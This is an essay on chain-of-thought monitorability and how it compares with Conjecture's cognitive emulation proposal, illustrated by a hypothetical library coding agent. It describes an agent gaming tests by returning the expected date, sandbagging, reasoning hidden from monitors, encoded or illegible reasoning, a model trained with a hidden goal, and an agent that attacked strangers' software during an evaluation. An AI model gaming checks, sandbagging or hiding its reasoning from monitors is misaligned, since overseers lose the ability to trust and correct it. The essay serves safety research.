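OpenAI disclosed the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that the damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The release was consistent with the 2025 requests, since a developer can take a score into account and still release the model.

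### A score for monitorability

Standard evaluations need a definition that researchers can test. The most widely used one comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Melody Guan and colleagues released in December 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Davies and Bearman take the stricter view that readable reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. METR's success in detecting clues from unfaithful reasoning counts against that view.

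*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes and reuses three kinds of test published by Guan and colleagues. In a process test, the monitor has to find out which steps the model took, for example whether a proof relied on a particular theorem. An outcome-property test concerns something researchers already know about the output, such as whether it is harmful. In an intervention test, researchers change the input, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check whether the monitor can tell why.

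The scoring of an intervention test takes some arithmetic. Suppose researchers run the library's coding agent 100 times with the expected date in a file it can open, and 100 times without that file. With the file, 60 runs end in code that merely returns the date. Without it, 15 runs still do, because the agent works out the date for itself and writes it in. The file accounts for at least the difference:

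attributable share = (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

So the file explains at least 45 of the 60 cheating runs. A monitor now reads the chains of thought from those 60 runs, looking for signs that the agent used the file, and flags 27 of them, or 45%. It would be unfair to mark the monitor down for missing all the other 33, since the file may have had nothing to do with 15 of them. The score therefore divides the share flagged by the attributable share, and caps the result at 1:

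corrected hit rate = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The monitor also has to leave innocent runs alone. If it correctly clears 90% of them, its true-negative rate is 0.90. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, combine the two rates in a measure they take from Guan and colleagues:

g-mean² = hit rate × true-negative rate = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of its rates is 0. With the correction, though, a monitor that tossed a coin in this example would have a hit rate of 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67, and would score about 0.33, so 0.54 is closer to guesswork than it looks.

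The correction is lenient in two other ways. It assigns all 27 flags to the 45 runs that the file caused, though some may belong to the other 15. As Bürger and colleagues point out, the attributable share is also a minimum, because the agent may have used the file in runs where it would have cheated anyway. If the true share is higher than 0.75, the score understates how much the monitor missed.

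Bürger and colleagues also leave the true-negative rate out of their measure. An experiment like this one shows how often a clue changed the outcome across many runs, but not whether it influenced any particular run, so researchers cannot reliably say for which runs a monitor should report no influence. Without the true-negative rate, a model that named everything in its prompt as an influence would get a perfect score.

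Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the monitor. The best average g-mean² was 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger. When scores were higher, the model tended to attend more to the prompt while reasoning and answering, and often attended less to its reasoning while answering. A model can apparently score well because its reasoning repeats the prompt's contents, even if its answer doesn't depend more on that reasoning.

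### How much a monitor gains from the reasoning

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints and compared their reasoning with the answers a user would see. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not. The figure was above 90% for two of the models, although answers that broke off early explain a little of this for one of them. Only 0.5% of cases mentioned the hint in the answer alone, so a monitor that reads the reasoning sees nearly all the acknowledgments that appear in either text.

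In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the chain of thought nor the user-facing answer acknowledged it, so even a better reader could not have found an admission. The comparison also favors the chain of thought because the only alternative is a user-facing answer, whereas a coding agent also leaves behind commands and edited files.

Monitors detect some types of misbehaviour more reliably than others. Bürger and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues' monitors reliably caught reward hacking in coding tasks, but that attempts to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, have had mixed results. They conclude that researchers cannot yet predict which misbehaviour a monitor will catch. In 2025 tests of deliberate evasion, models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the tasks were hard enough that they had to write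 it out.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, so a raw comparison between two models is misleading if one writes much more than the other. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses their public tests to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports similar monitorability for Google's Gemma and its relative DiffusionGemma, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every monitorability test. DiffusionGemma produces text in blocks called canvases, and its reasoning ran over many of them in sequence, so it may have depended on written text in much the same way as Gemma's did.

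Xiong and colleagues found that harder test questions consistently gave lower monitorability scores, although the argument about depth might lead one to expect the opposite. I think the result is compatible with that argument's claim that long serial work must appear in the text. Most of these tests ask the monitor to detect the use of a planted hint, which lets the model avoid the hard reasoning. The harder the question, the more the model gains by taking the hint, and taking it requires hardly any writing. The result is still a reason not to assume that a hard task makes every part of the model's behaviour visible.

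### Necessary reasoning that leaves out an influence

Bürger and colleagues tested that assumption by giving open models three difficult classification tasks, two of them medical. In one, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. For each fact, the researchers removed the sentence that contained it and sampled at least a thousand new chains of thought to see how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. They also made the model answer immediately. If it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time, they counted the chain of thought as necessary, since the model could hardly have known the answer beforehand and made up reasons afterwards.

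Another language model read the chains of thought and judged whether each fact played an active part in the reasoning or was only mentioned. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which the chain of thought was necessary, and a field named "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The two facts almost never appeared as influences in the reasoning. On the other medical task, sex and age also had effects that were often missing from the chains of thought.

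This resembles the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. With a language model, researchers can also test where the influence entered. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, cut it off at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and added the sex to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and the figure for the thyroxine field was about 14%. Most of the influence therefore came from changes in what the model wrote in its reasoning, although the model did not identify it there.

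To make sense of this, the paper replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary chains of thought with four levels. The library's coding agent can illustrate them:

| Level | What has to be true | The library's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the chain of thought at all | It copies the expected date from the test |
| 1 | The model needs the chain of thought to reach its answer | It must reason in writing to find the right file, but can decide to cheat in one silent step |
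| 2 | The property of interest cannot act separately from the chain of thought | A leaning towards whatever passes the tests affects many small choices along the way |
| 3 | The model must spend a run of consecutive forward passes mainly on that property | It plans how to get the shortcut past a reviewer |

The failures with the patient's sex and the thyroxine field reached Level 2. Bürger and colleagues suspect that at Level 3 the chain of thought becomes monitorable when the sequence of steps is long enough, provided that training has not worked against this, the reasoning is legible and the model has little control over what it writes. Earlier tests in which monitors did almost perfectly on necessary reasoning were very likely at Level 3.

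If Bürger and colleagues are right, the argument of Korbak and colleagues works best for deliberate plans and much less well for leanings. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a chain of thought might contain only innocent-looking reasoning even on a hard task. The new experiments show this happening without any attempt to hide, although only in models of up to 31 billion parameters and with harmless influences. Bürger and colleagues leave for later work the question of which level sabotage or deception would reach. A coding agent that had picked up a general preference for passing tests over correct code could do a good deal of damage at Level 2, and its reasoning about the leap year might look like ordinary hurried programming.

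## How do the two proposals compare, and did one grow out of the other?

A developer could do everything Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 and still end up with the kind of system Conjecture warned against in 2023.

### The demands compared

| | Cognitive emulation (2023) | Chain-of-thought monitorability (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What people must be able to understand | The whole system, with any remaining Magic marked | The chain of thought, well enough for a monitor to flag misbehaviour |
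| Where the legibility comes from | Engineers design it in | Models pick it up from human text and happen to keep it |
| Limit on capability | The human range | None |
| Training that developers may use | Separate training of components for specific tasks | Any, if developers weigh its effect on monitorability |
| Cost in performance | A slower route to advanced AI | Little at first, then any gains a developer gives up to keep the text readable |
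| What success promises | A system whose abilities and failures people can predict | A better chance of catching misbehaviour |

Conjecture defined the approach it opposed as roughly "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL [reinforcement learning] + other junk". That is a fair description of the reasoning models whose chains of thought Korbak and colleagues want to preserve.

Partial success is much more useful under the 2025 request than under CoEm. Korbak and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought can be a valuable extra layer of safety even if it doesn't represent the whole reasoning process. If the library's coding agent wrote down its intention in eight out of ten attempts to cheat the test, a monitor could catch most of the cheating. But a CoEm would have failed if hidden computation affected two results out of ten, because an engineer who finds one unmarked piece of Magic can no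 longer trust the marks anywhere else.

The source of the legibility affects how easily a developer can lose it. In his 2025 talk, Korbak attributed readable reasoning to luck and added that it had been "very far from clear" that AI agents would develop this way. Nobody adopted chains of thought to make AI safer. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* traces the technique to users of the web forum 4chan, who found that a language model could use its own output as scratch paper. Researchers then formalised it as "Scratchpad" in 2021 and "Chain-of-Thought" in 2022.

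Conjecture would have made legibility part of the specification, so an engineer could not have given it up without changing the design. A developer whose model is legible by luck can lose that legibility through a change made for some other reason. For example, Korbak and colleagues mention a penalty on long reasoning, which might lead a model to skip important steps. The developer would find out only by testing, which is one reason the 2025 request starts with evaluations.

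*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes a middle course between relying on models that happen to reason in readable text and designing them to do so. Researchers would look for architectures that put more of a model's reasoning into text, so that reasoning in activations, or "neuralese", does not become the norm. Models would then have to write out more of their reasoning, though not necessarily in plain English.

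The 2025 proposal sets no limit on capability. A model could be better than any human at breaking into computers and still count as monitorable if it wrote its plans where a monitor could read them. Conjecture would have rejected that model because of its capability, even if it wrote its plans clearly.

The proposals take nearly opposite approaches to training. Conjecture wanted engineers to decide what each reasoning component was for, whereas Korbak and colleagues trust a chain of thought partly because no grader has shaped it. They still warn that a firm commitment to keep chains of thought as they are could rule out useful forms of process supervision.

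The two proposals therefore require sacrifices at different times. Conjecture asked developers to accept a slower path from the start. Developers of reasoning models give up almost nothing at first, because writing out the reasoning makes the models more capable. They face a tradeoff only when a better-performing model would be harder to read. This makes the 2025 request much easier to accept, but a developer's initial agreement is little evidence of what it will do when keeping the reasoning readable means giving up performance.

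Conjecture also had a more ambitious hope, that people could use bounded systems to speed up alignment research and so end the period of acute danger before anyone deployed the first AGI. Korbak and colleagues hoped for one useful layer of monitoring among several whose failures would not coincide.

### From Ought to OpenAI's o1

The idea of supervising how an AI system reasons is older than either proposal. A few months before Conjecture had its first ideas for CoEm, Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argued that developers should favor supervising a system's process over supervising its outcomes. In what Ought called a process-based system, engineers build the system from steps that people understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimize the whole system end to end and supervise only the final results.

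Ought illustrated the difference with a system that answers questions. In the outcome-based version, engineers train one network to turn questions into answers. In the process-based version, they train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and summarise them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. OpenAI's WebGPT falls in between because it kept those steps but learned to write whichever queries led to highly rated answers. Ought used the process-based approach to build its research assistant, Elicit.

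A process-based coding agent for the library would learn from programmers how to read a failed test, find the faulty code and propose a correction. Its training would not depend on whether the test passed, so the training would not favour a line that merely returned 5 March 2024. Ought called this "safety by construction", but conceded that the history of machine learning gave reason to doubt the approach. Researchers in vision and language had started with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end ones, and nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive again.

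Ought also warned that a system can look more understandable than it is. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a network that seems to model the game, but that network need not represent the game in a way people can interpret, because training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to earn more reward. Similarly, when engineers begin with meaningful parts and then tune them all to raise one overall score, the parts gradually lose their separate meanings as the score rises.

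This argument applies to chains of thought too. By Ought's definition, DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an outcome-based system, and it would be one even if its text read like clear reasoning steps. The model learned the human meanings of its words in pretraining, but outcome-based training doesn't maintain those meanings. Korbak and colleagues list the drift away from legible English among the main threats to monitorability.

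Tamera Lanham came much closer to the 2025 request in *Externalized reasoning oversight*, posted on 3 August 2022. She wanted to force language models to think out loud, and to check the text for deception, power-seeking and other reasoning that people would disapprove of. Researchers would need tests to show that the reasoning was authentic, by which she meant that disapproved reasoning could not go undetected. They would also need models that passed the tests, and tools for overseeing what those models wrote.

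Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so that it could do less in a single pass and would depend more on written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues later used the limit on serial reasoning in a single pass to explain why existing models are monitorable, whereas Lanham wanted to tighten it. She also proposed automated tools that would scan a model's reasoning before it acted and stop the action if they found something wrong. She considered training models on people's approval of their reasoning, but warned that this could push the models to obfuscate it, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

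Her post therefore already contained most of the 2025 argument, at a time when researchers still got chains of thought mainly by prompting. She asked for more than Korbak and colleagues did, who accept a chain of thought that leaves out some reasoning.

One reader objected that an AI could cause a catastrophe as a side effect, without ever thinking about the people it harmed. For example, if the library asked its agent to free some disk space, the agent might delete old loan records because they are large. Its reasoning would contain nothing about the readers or librarians who need those records, so a monitor would have to infer the harm. Lanham conceded the point, replying that she was trying to address only reasoning that people would disapprove of and that other dangers would remain. The objection applies equally to the 2025 version.

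Another reader thought such models would have a "legibility penalty", because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. The same reader predicted that rewarding correct conclusions would pull a model's wording away from human language, because the model would do better if it packed more information into each token. R1-Zero later mixed English and Chinese, which gave this prediction some support, though mixing languages is different from inventing a denser one.

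Lanham later worked at Anthropic, where in 2023 she and her colleagues published *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. They altered models' chains of thought to test whether the answers depended on them. Smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger, more capable ones, and models were less faithful on easier versions of an addition task. This fits the view that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning mainly when the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. In 2025 Anthropic cited the paper when it listed chain-of-thought faithfulness among the research directions it wanted others to pursue.

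OpenAI was meanwhile exploring the kind of training that Korbak and colleagues would treat with caution. In 2023 its researchers trained a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to grade each step of mathematical solutions, and found it much more reliable than one trained on final answers. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI hoped that, if the results held outside mathematics, the method might prove "both more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision".

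When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it said it might one day want to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating the user. For that to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". The software developer Simon Willison quotes this explanation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

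This leaves open whether OpenAI graded o1's reasoning in other ways, though people sometimes take it to mean that the reasoning went entirely ungraded. A grader could have rewarded valid steps or penalised long-winded ones without enforcing any policy. OpenAI also described putting its behaviour policies into the chain of thought as an effective way to teach a model human values. Readers had trouble reconciling the two statements. One suggested that o1 might have learned to reason about the rules without anyone grading whether its reasoning obeyed them. Others suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for hiding the chain of thought from users, since rivals could have trained their own models on it.

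Whatever its other motives, OpenAI had now linked a training decision to the ability to monitor a model afterwards. This is the closest precedent for what Korbak and colleagues asked of the whole industry ten months later.

### Descent, convergence or a common ancestor?

Korbak and colleagues could have arrived at their 2025 request by taking up Conjecture's CoEm programme and reducing its scope. The dates allow this, and both groups wanted to see how AI systems reason. But Korbak and colleagues cite nothing by Conjecture, and none of them lists it as an affiliation. They had no rule against citing forum posts, since they cite one from the Alignment Forum, where Conjecture had published its proposal. Still, the omission is only weak evidence against direct descent, because they also left out Ought's post and Lanham's 2022 post, although some of them certainly knew of those.

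No published work appears to call monitorability a successor to CoEm, so the claim of descent is an interpretation. The closest thing to such a claim is a critique of o1 whose author worried that reinforcement learning would make models' reasoning unreadable. The critic also thought that language models mostly do what they appear to be doing, which lets people try approaches like cognitive emulation. On that view, the good behaviour of ordinary models is a starting point for building a CoEm. The critic did not suggest that monitoring had replaced CoEm.

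There is more evidence that the two proposals converged independently than that one grew out of the other. Conjecture started from distrust of neural networks, while the 2025 request depended on a technique that other people had developed to make those networks more capable. Korbak's remark about luck fits this history. One attendee of a July 2026 workshop on monitorability reported that researchers there generally agreed it was lucky that chains of thought could be used for monitoring at all.

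But luck explains only why there was so much readable reasoning to monitor by 2025. The plan to monitor it was hardly an independent discovery, because Lanham had proposed using such reasoning for oversight three years earlier, and people who knew her work helped write the 2025 paper.

The evidence that both proposals grew out of process-based oversight comes mostly from acknowledgements and author lists. Conjecture said that similar ideas had been proposed by Ought, by Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, and "to a certain degree" by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ought had thanked Christiano for discussions and described Olah's research as complementary to its own. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* adds that Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post when he wrote about the approach, but said he had got the idea mainly from Christiano.

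Several people connect Ought and Lanham with the 2025 paper:

- Owain Evans gave Ought feedback on a draft. Lanham thanked him for conversations about her post, and he is an author of the 2025 paper.
- Evan Hubinger, another of its authors, also talked with Lanham about her post and then worked with her on the 2023 faithfulness paper, as did Ethan Perez. Korbak and colleagues cite that paper.
- Jonathan Uesato discussed Ought's ideas with it and commented on the draft. Later in 2022 he was first author of a study comparing process-based and outcome-based feedback, which Korbak and colleagues also cite.

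These connections show that people in a small field knew one another's ideas, but not where an argument came from. Conjecture said only that the earlier ideas were similar, so it may have arrived at its own separately. Korbak and colleagues cite Uesato's study as an example of training that might make a chain of thought less faithful. Bowen Baker, one of their senior authors, had worked on OpenAI's 2023 research into grading reasoning steps. If both proposals grew out of process-based oversight, Korbak and colleagues kept the practice of examining a model's reasoning in their 2025 paper but were wary of training on the results.

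A member of Ought noticed the beginnings of this split in 2022. Replying to Lanham, the member called her plan similar to Ought's own bet, but said that Ought avoided end-to-end optimization of the reasoning, while she did not rule it out. Ought broke a task into steps that did not share the larger context, partly to make sure that the written reasoning was complete and really produced the conclusion. It also wanted to limit "the amount of black-box compute", which is very close to Conjecture's later aim of minimizing Magic.

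Common ancestry is therefore the best-supported reading, but only for the general idea of overseeing how a system reaches its results. Conjecture developed Ought's ideas about how to build systems, adding the requirements that the steps be human-like and the capabilities bounded. Lanham kept the oversight but was willing to apply it to models trained end to end. Documented connections link the 2025 paper to her work, but not to Conjecture's.

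## Which guarantees are lost when only the chain of thought can be read?

Conjecture wanted people to be able to rely on five properties of a finished CoEm. If the library instead uses an ordinary reasoning model as its coding agent and can read only the agent's chain of thought, none of the five is guaranteed, though the text still gives some evidence.

| Guarantee | What the chain of thought still offers | Where the library could look for more |
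|---|---|---|
| Same reasons as a human | An account of the steps, which may not be the true one | Experiments that change a suspected cause |
| No unaccounted computation | A limit on how long a series of steps can stay unwritten | Tools that examine activations |
| Known location of what people do not understand | Almost nothing, since one network produces every token | Partial explanations with their gaps marked |
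| A capability bound | A minimum, from what the agent has done | Capability tests and limits on access |
| Familiar failures | A chance to notice odd reasoning early | Records of how such agents have failed |

### Reasons that only sound human

Suppose the agent writes that 2024 is a leap year, so February has 29 days, and then fixes the calendar calculation. A programmer could have made the same change for the same reason. But the agent might have written the same sentence even if its internal computation had reached the fix in some other way.

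In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch of this kind in simple arithmetic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, by building a more interpretable stand-in for it. Many of the stand-in's units, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They traced how the features influenced one another, then suppressed some of them in Haiku itself to see whether its behaviour changed as the trace predicted.

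To add 36 and 59, Haiku ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns to add by a different process. Its explanation therefore may not match its calculation, just as the explanations given by Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did not match how they had chosen.

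Part of Haiku's method resembled how people add, since many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. Haiku gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation was not a chain of thought that could have helped produce the answer.

In another set of examples, Haiku wrote out its steps before giving an answer. It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku's reasoning then gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The trace indicated that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's figure, and when the researchers changed that figure, the reasoning ended at the new one. Without a suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. But when the problem required the square root of 0.64,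 Haiku did compute the square root of 64, and it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

The library's agent could also work backwards from the answer. It might see that the test expects 5 March and write that the library gives an extra day on loans that run past the end of a month. A reviewer who didn't know the lending rules could easily accept this. To find out where the date came from, the library could change the expected date in the test to 7 March and run the agent again. If the agent now writes that the library gives three extra days, it is taking the date from the test and making up a rule to justify it.

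Evidence that chains of thought leave out influences dates to at least 2023. Korbak and colleagues cited Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) when they called reasoning traces incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports hint tests on 12 models, with 10,506 influenced answers. An overseer who read the reasoning in those tests would learn of the influence about 88% of the time. That is useful for monitoring but much weaker than the guarantee Conjecture had in mind.

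Models also give misleading accounts when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions that contain a blatantly illogical step the model does not admit to. To test whether models had failed to recognise such steps as illogical, the researchers had them grade their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, found fault with all 13 solutions in which human checkers had confirmed such an error. The researchers took results like this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of their errors. However, Sonnet also found fault with 40 of the other 56 solutions, which weakens this evidence. A reader who checks the logic line by line can at least see these shortcuts, but could not have seen the source of Haiku's 0.8.

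Even an accurate sentence may not settle why a model acted. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, discusses this in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He cites studies in which single sentences in a chain of thought make an outcome more or less likely without determining it, so a stated reason often fits several incompatible explanations. If the library's agent writes that returning the expected date is quicker, it may have a general preference for passing tests, or it may have judged the calendar code to be outside its task. The library can reject the change in either case, but clearer instructions would correct the second fault and might not affect the first.

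### Computation that never becomes text

A CoEm was supposed to do no background computation that affected the result, unless the design openly allowed for it. Ordinary language models do a good deal of such computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it reaches the answer, Austin, partly by identifying the state as Texas, without writing the word. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Haiku also plans rhymes in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of the next line. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

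These examples are harmless, but the same researchers also looked inside a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden goal. It had learned to satisfy the known biases of reward models, and its training had penalised it for mentioning them. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features connected with these biases were active whenever the model was talking with a user. The clearest of them was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 sentences presented outside a conversation. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

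If the library's agent had a similar standing preference for whatever passes the tests, a reviewer might never see it in the chain of thought, however carefully they read. An agent with the preference and one without it could write the same paragraph about leap years. A benign chain of thought therefore does not rule out other reasoning in the activations.

Reading the chain of thought still gives some assurance, because a long series of dependent steps has to go through written tokens. An agent that writes 2,000 words about the calendar has enough forward passes to consider many other matters without writing about them, but it can't carry one unwritten argument through all those passes, so it can't reason very deeply about any one matter.

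This limit protects the library only if the agent is not using ordinary words as a private code. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls such a code encoded reasoning and tests for it by paraphrase. Researchers reword the chain of thought without changing its meaning. If the model can no longer complete the reasoning, it probably relied partly on the original wording. The library could paraphrase its agent's notes on February and let the agent continue. If the agent failed, the library would need to check the paraphrase, which might have left out a file name. Success would be evidence against a code in the wording, but it would not show what happened in the activations.

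Researchers need other tools to check the activations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chains of thought as a way to interpret a model. It recommends further verification, such as activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking the monitor itself by testing whether tools that examine the model's internals also pick out the words the monitor treats as important.

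These tools are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also did not find out why Haiku attended to the user's suggested answer.

### Where the Magic is

One network writes every token in the library's agent, so labeling the Magic would mean labeling the whole agent, which would not help a reviewer decide where to look. A reviewer can often find the sentence where the reasoning first goes wrong, which is a good place to start, but the cause may lie in the computation behind an earlier sentence that looked fine.

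Conjecture wanted a system's design to mark where understanding stops before anyone ran the system. Lindsey and colleagues come closer to this than any chain of thought does. Their replacement model never reproduces the original model exactly, so they add "error nodes" to their diagrams to represent the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they give engineers a better idea of how much the explanation leaves out and show roughly where understanding stops. However, each diagram covers only one prompt, and the method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.

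### Reading sets no ceiling on ability

A transcript shows only the minimum a system can do, so it can't establish a capability bound, which is a maximum. If the library's agent once writes and carries out a plan to get into the server that records test results, the library knows that it can. A thousand transcripts containing only date calculations show that the agent can do date calculations, but they don't show that it is unable to get into the server.

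If the agent writes that it has no idea how to get into the server, that is only weak evidence that it can't. The agent could be mistaken, since models have limited insight into their own abilities. Haiku, for example, claimed to have a calculator when it did not, and it wrongly described how it adds. The agent could also be sandbagging, which means deliberately understating its abilities.

Developers therefore estimate capability with separate tests, and those have trouble setting a maximum too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test that the company used to judge how dangerous this coding agent might be in cyberattacks:

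- professional-level hacking competitions, with 16 attempts at each challenge
- known kinds of flaw in web applications, which the agent had to find and exploit without seeing the source code
- complete operations against a simulated network

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. On the web applications it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level it calls High, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real target difficult, such as defenders who might notice the attack. It treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. Even after running all these experiments, OpenAI could not determine the limits of its own model's abilities, and someone who can only read transcripts knows far less about them.

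Ordinary transcripts may also understate what a model can do at its best. Apollo Research scored GPT-5.3-Codex on sabotage tasks by taking the best of ten attempts. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, according to the system card passages quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Someone who read only one attempt at each task would miss the other nine, quite possibly including the most successful one.

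However, chains of thought can make capability tests more reliable. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning can show that a model had memorised an answer, failed because of a bug in the test, or detected that it was being tested. Any of these would give a developer reason to distrust the score.

A developer can also limit what an agent can reach. OpenAI runs its Codex agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default has no network access and lets them edit files only in the current workspace. Users can relax these limits. For the library, the default limits can substitute for part of the capability bound, because an agent with no connection to the server can't alter the test results there. But they restrict the agent's access without reducing its ability, so they hold only if the agent lacks the ability to break out.

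Conjecture's bound, the human range, may be less definite than it sounds. One commenter on Conjecture's post observed that people were bad at arithmetic until the invention of positional notation, in which a digit's value depends on its place, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. Nobody knows which other abilities a system with human-like thinking might gain from a better notation, so even a perfect CoEm could do things that no human has done.

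### Unfamiliar words and unfamiliar mistakes

The library's reviewer has years of experience with programmers' mistakes. That experience helps with the coding agent only if the agent makes similar mistakes and the reviewer can follow what it writes.

Some of the mistakes AI models make are similar to human ones. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made during the task. Programmers have long overwritten one another's work, and they know to keep backups. OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the model for leaving those edits alone.

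Other failures are much stranger. The Cognitive Revolution episode with Schoen describes an agent that became fixated on two real people on GitHub, the code-sharing site, who had nothing to do with the evaluation it was taking. The agent had apparently got confused during one of many rounds of compaction, in which a system condenses earlier text to make room for more. It spent the rest of the run on a supply-chain attack against them, which means tampering with software they rely on. People also misremember names, but few would respond by attacking a stranger's software.

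Schoen argued that when transcripts are this long, no person can reliably reconstruct why a model did what it did. Increasingly, models that summarise the transcript for a person cannot either. This is true even when every sentence is in plain English.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports, citing Apollo, that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The change in script does not by itself make the reasoning illegible, since a monitor that knows several languages may read it without difficulty. Still, the share rose more than thirtyfold between two models that the same company released about half a year apart, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

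OpenAI's models have also used English words in ways that English speakers do not. Schoen discusses a private shorthand that includes "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers". These words are harder for a monitor to interpret than Chinese would be, because their dictionary meanings may not match how the model uses them. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports, based on its author's experience, that o3's reasoning on hard science questions typically begins in an odd but readable style and soon becomes very difficult to follow.

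Claims of illegible reasoning also need checking. A 2025 paper by a researcher who posts as Jozdien reported that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote gibberish when answering 100 hard science questions. A language model gave R1's responses an average illegibility score of 4.30, and 29.4% scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average fell to about 2.3, and no response scored above 5.

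The new host's version of R1 also answered more accurately. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Such a large improvement with clearer text suggests that the gibberish was not a powerful private language. A faulty installation at the first host explains the gibberish better. Jozdien accepted that the results were contaminated, but added that a model might still get some use out of text that people can't read, even if it would do better with clearer text.

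Some experiments have produced illegible reasoning without any loss of accuracy. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained smaller models derived from R1 to solve mathematical problems under various training settings. Several settings produced high accuracy but nonsensical tokens in the reasoning, especially those with a high sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often. The library therefore could not rely on wrong due dates to detect that the agent's reasoning had stopped making sense.

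This evidence justifies a modest worry. The five reasoning models that Emmons and colleagues scored in 2025 were almost entirely legible, and the most dramatic finding about R1 is no longer credible. But nothing in the 2025 proposal keeps a model's language or mistakes within human experience, and there are now examples of both falling outside it.

### A confession and a silence

A monitor's flag and a monitor's silence are different evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how different. The rule gives the probability of a cause after an observation:

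P(cheated | observation) = P(observation | cheated) × P(cheated) ÷ P(observation)

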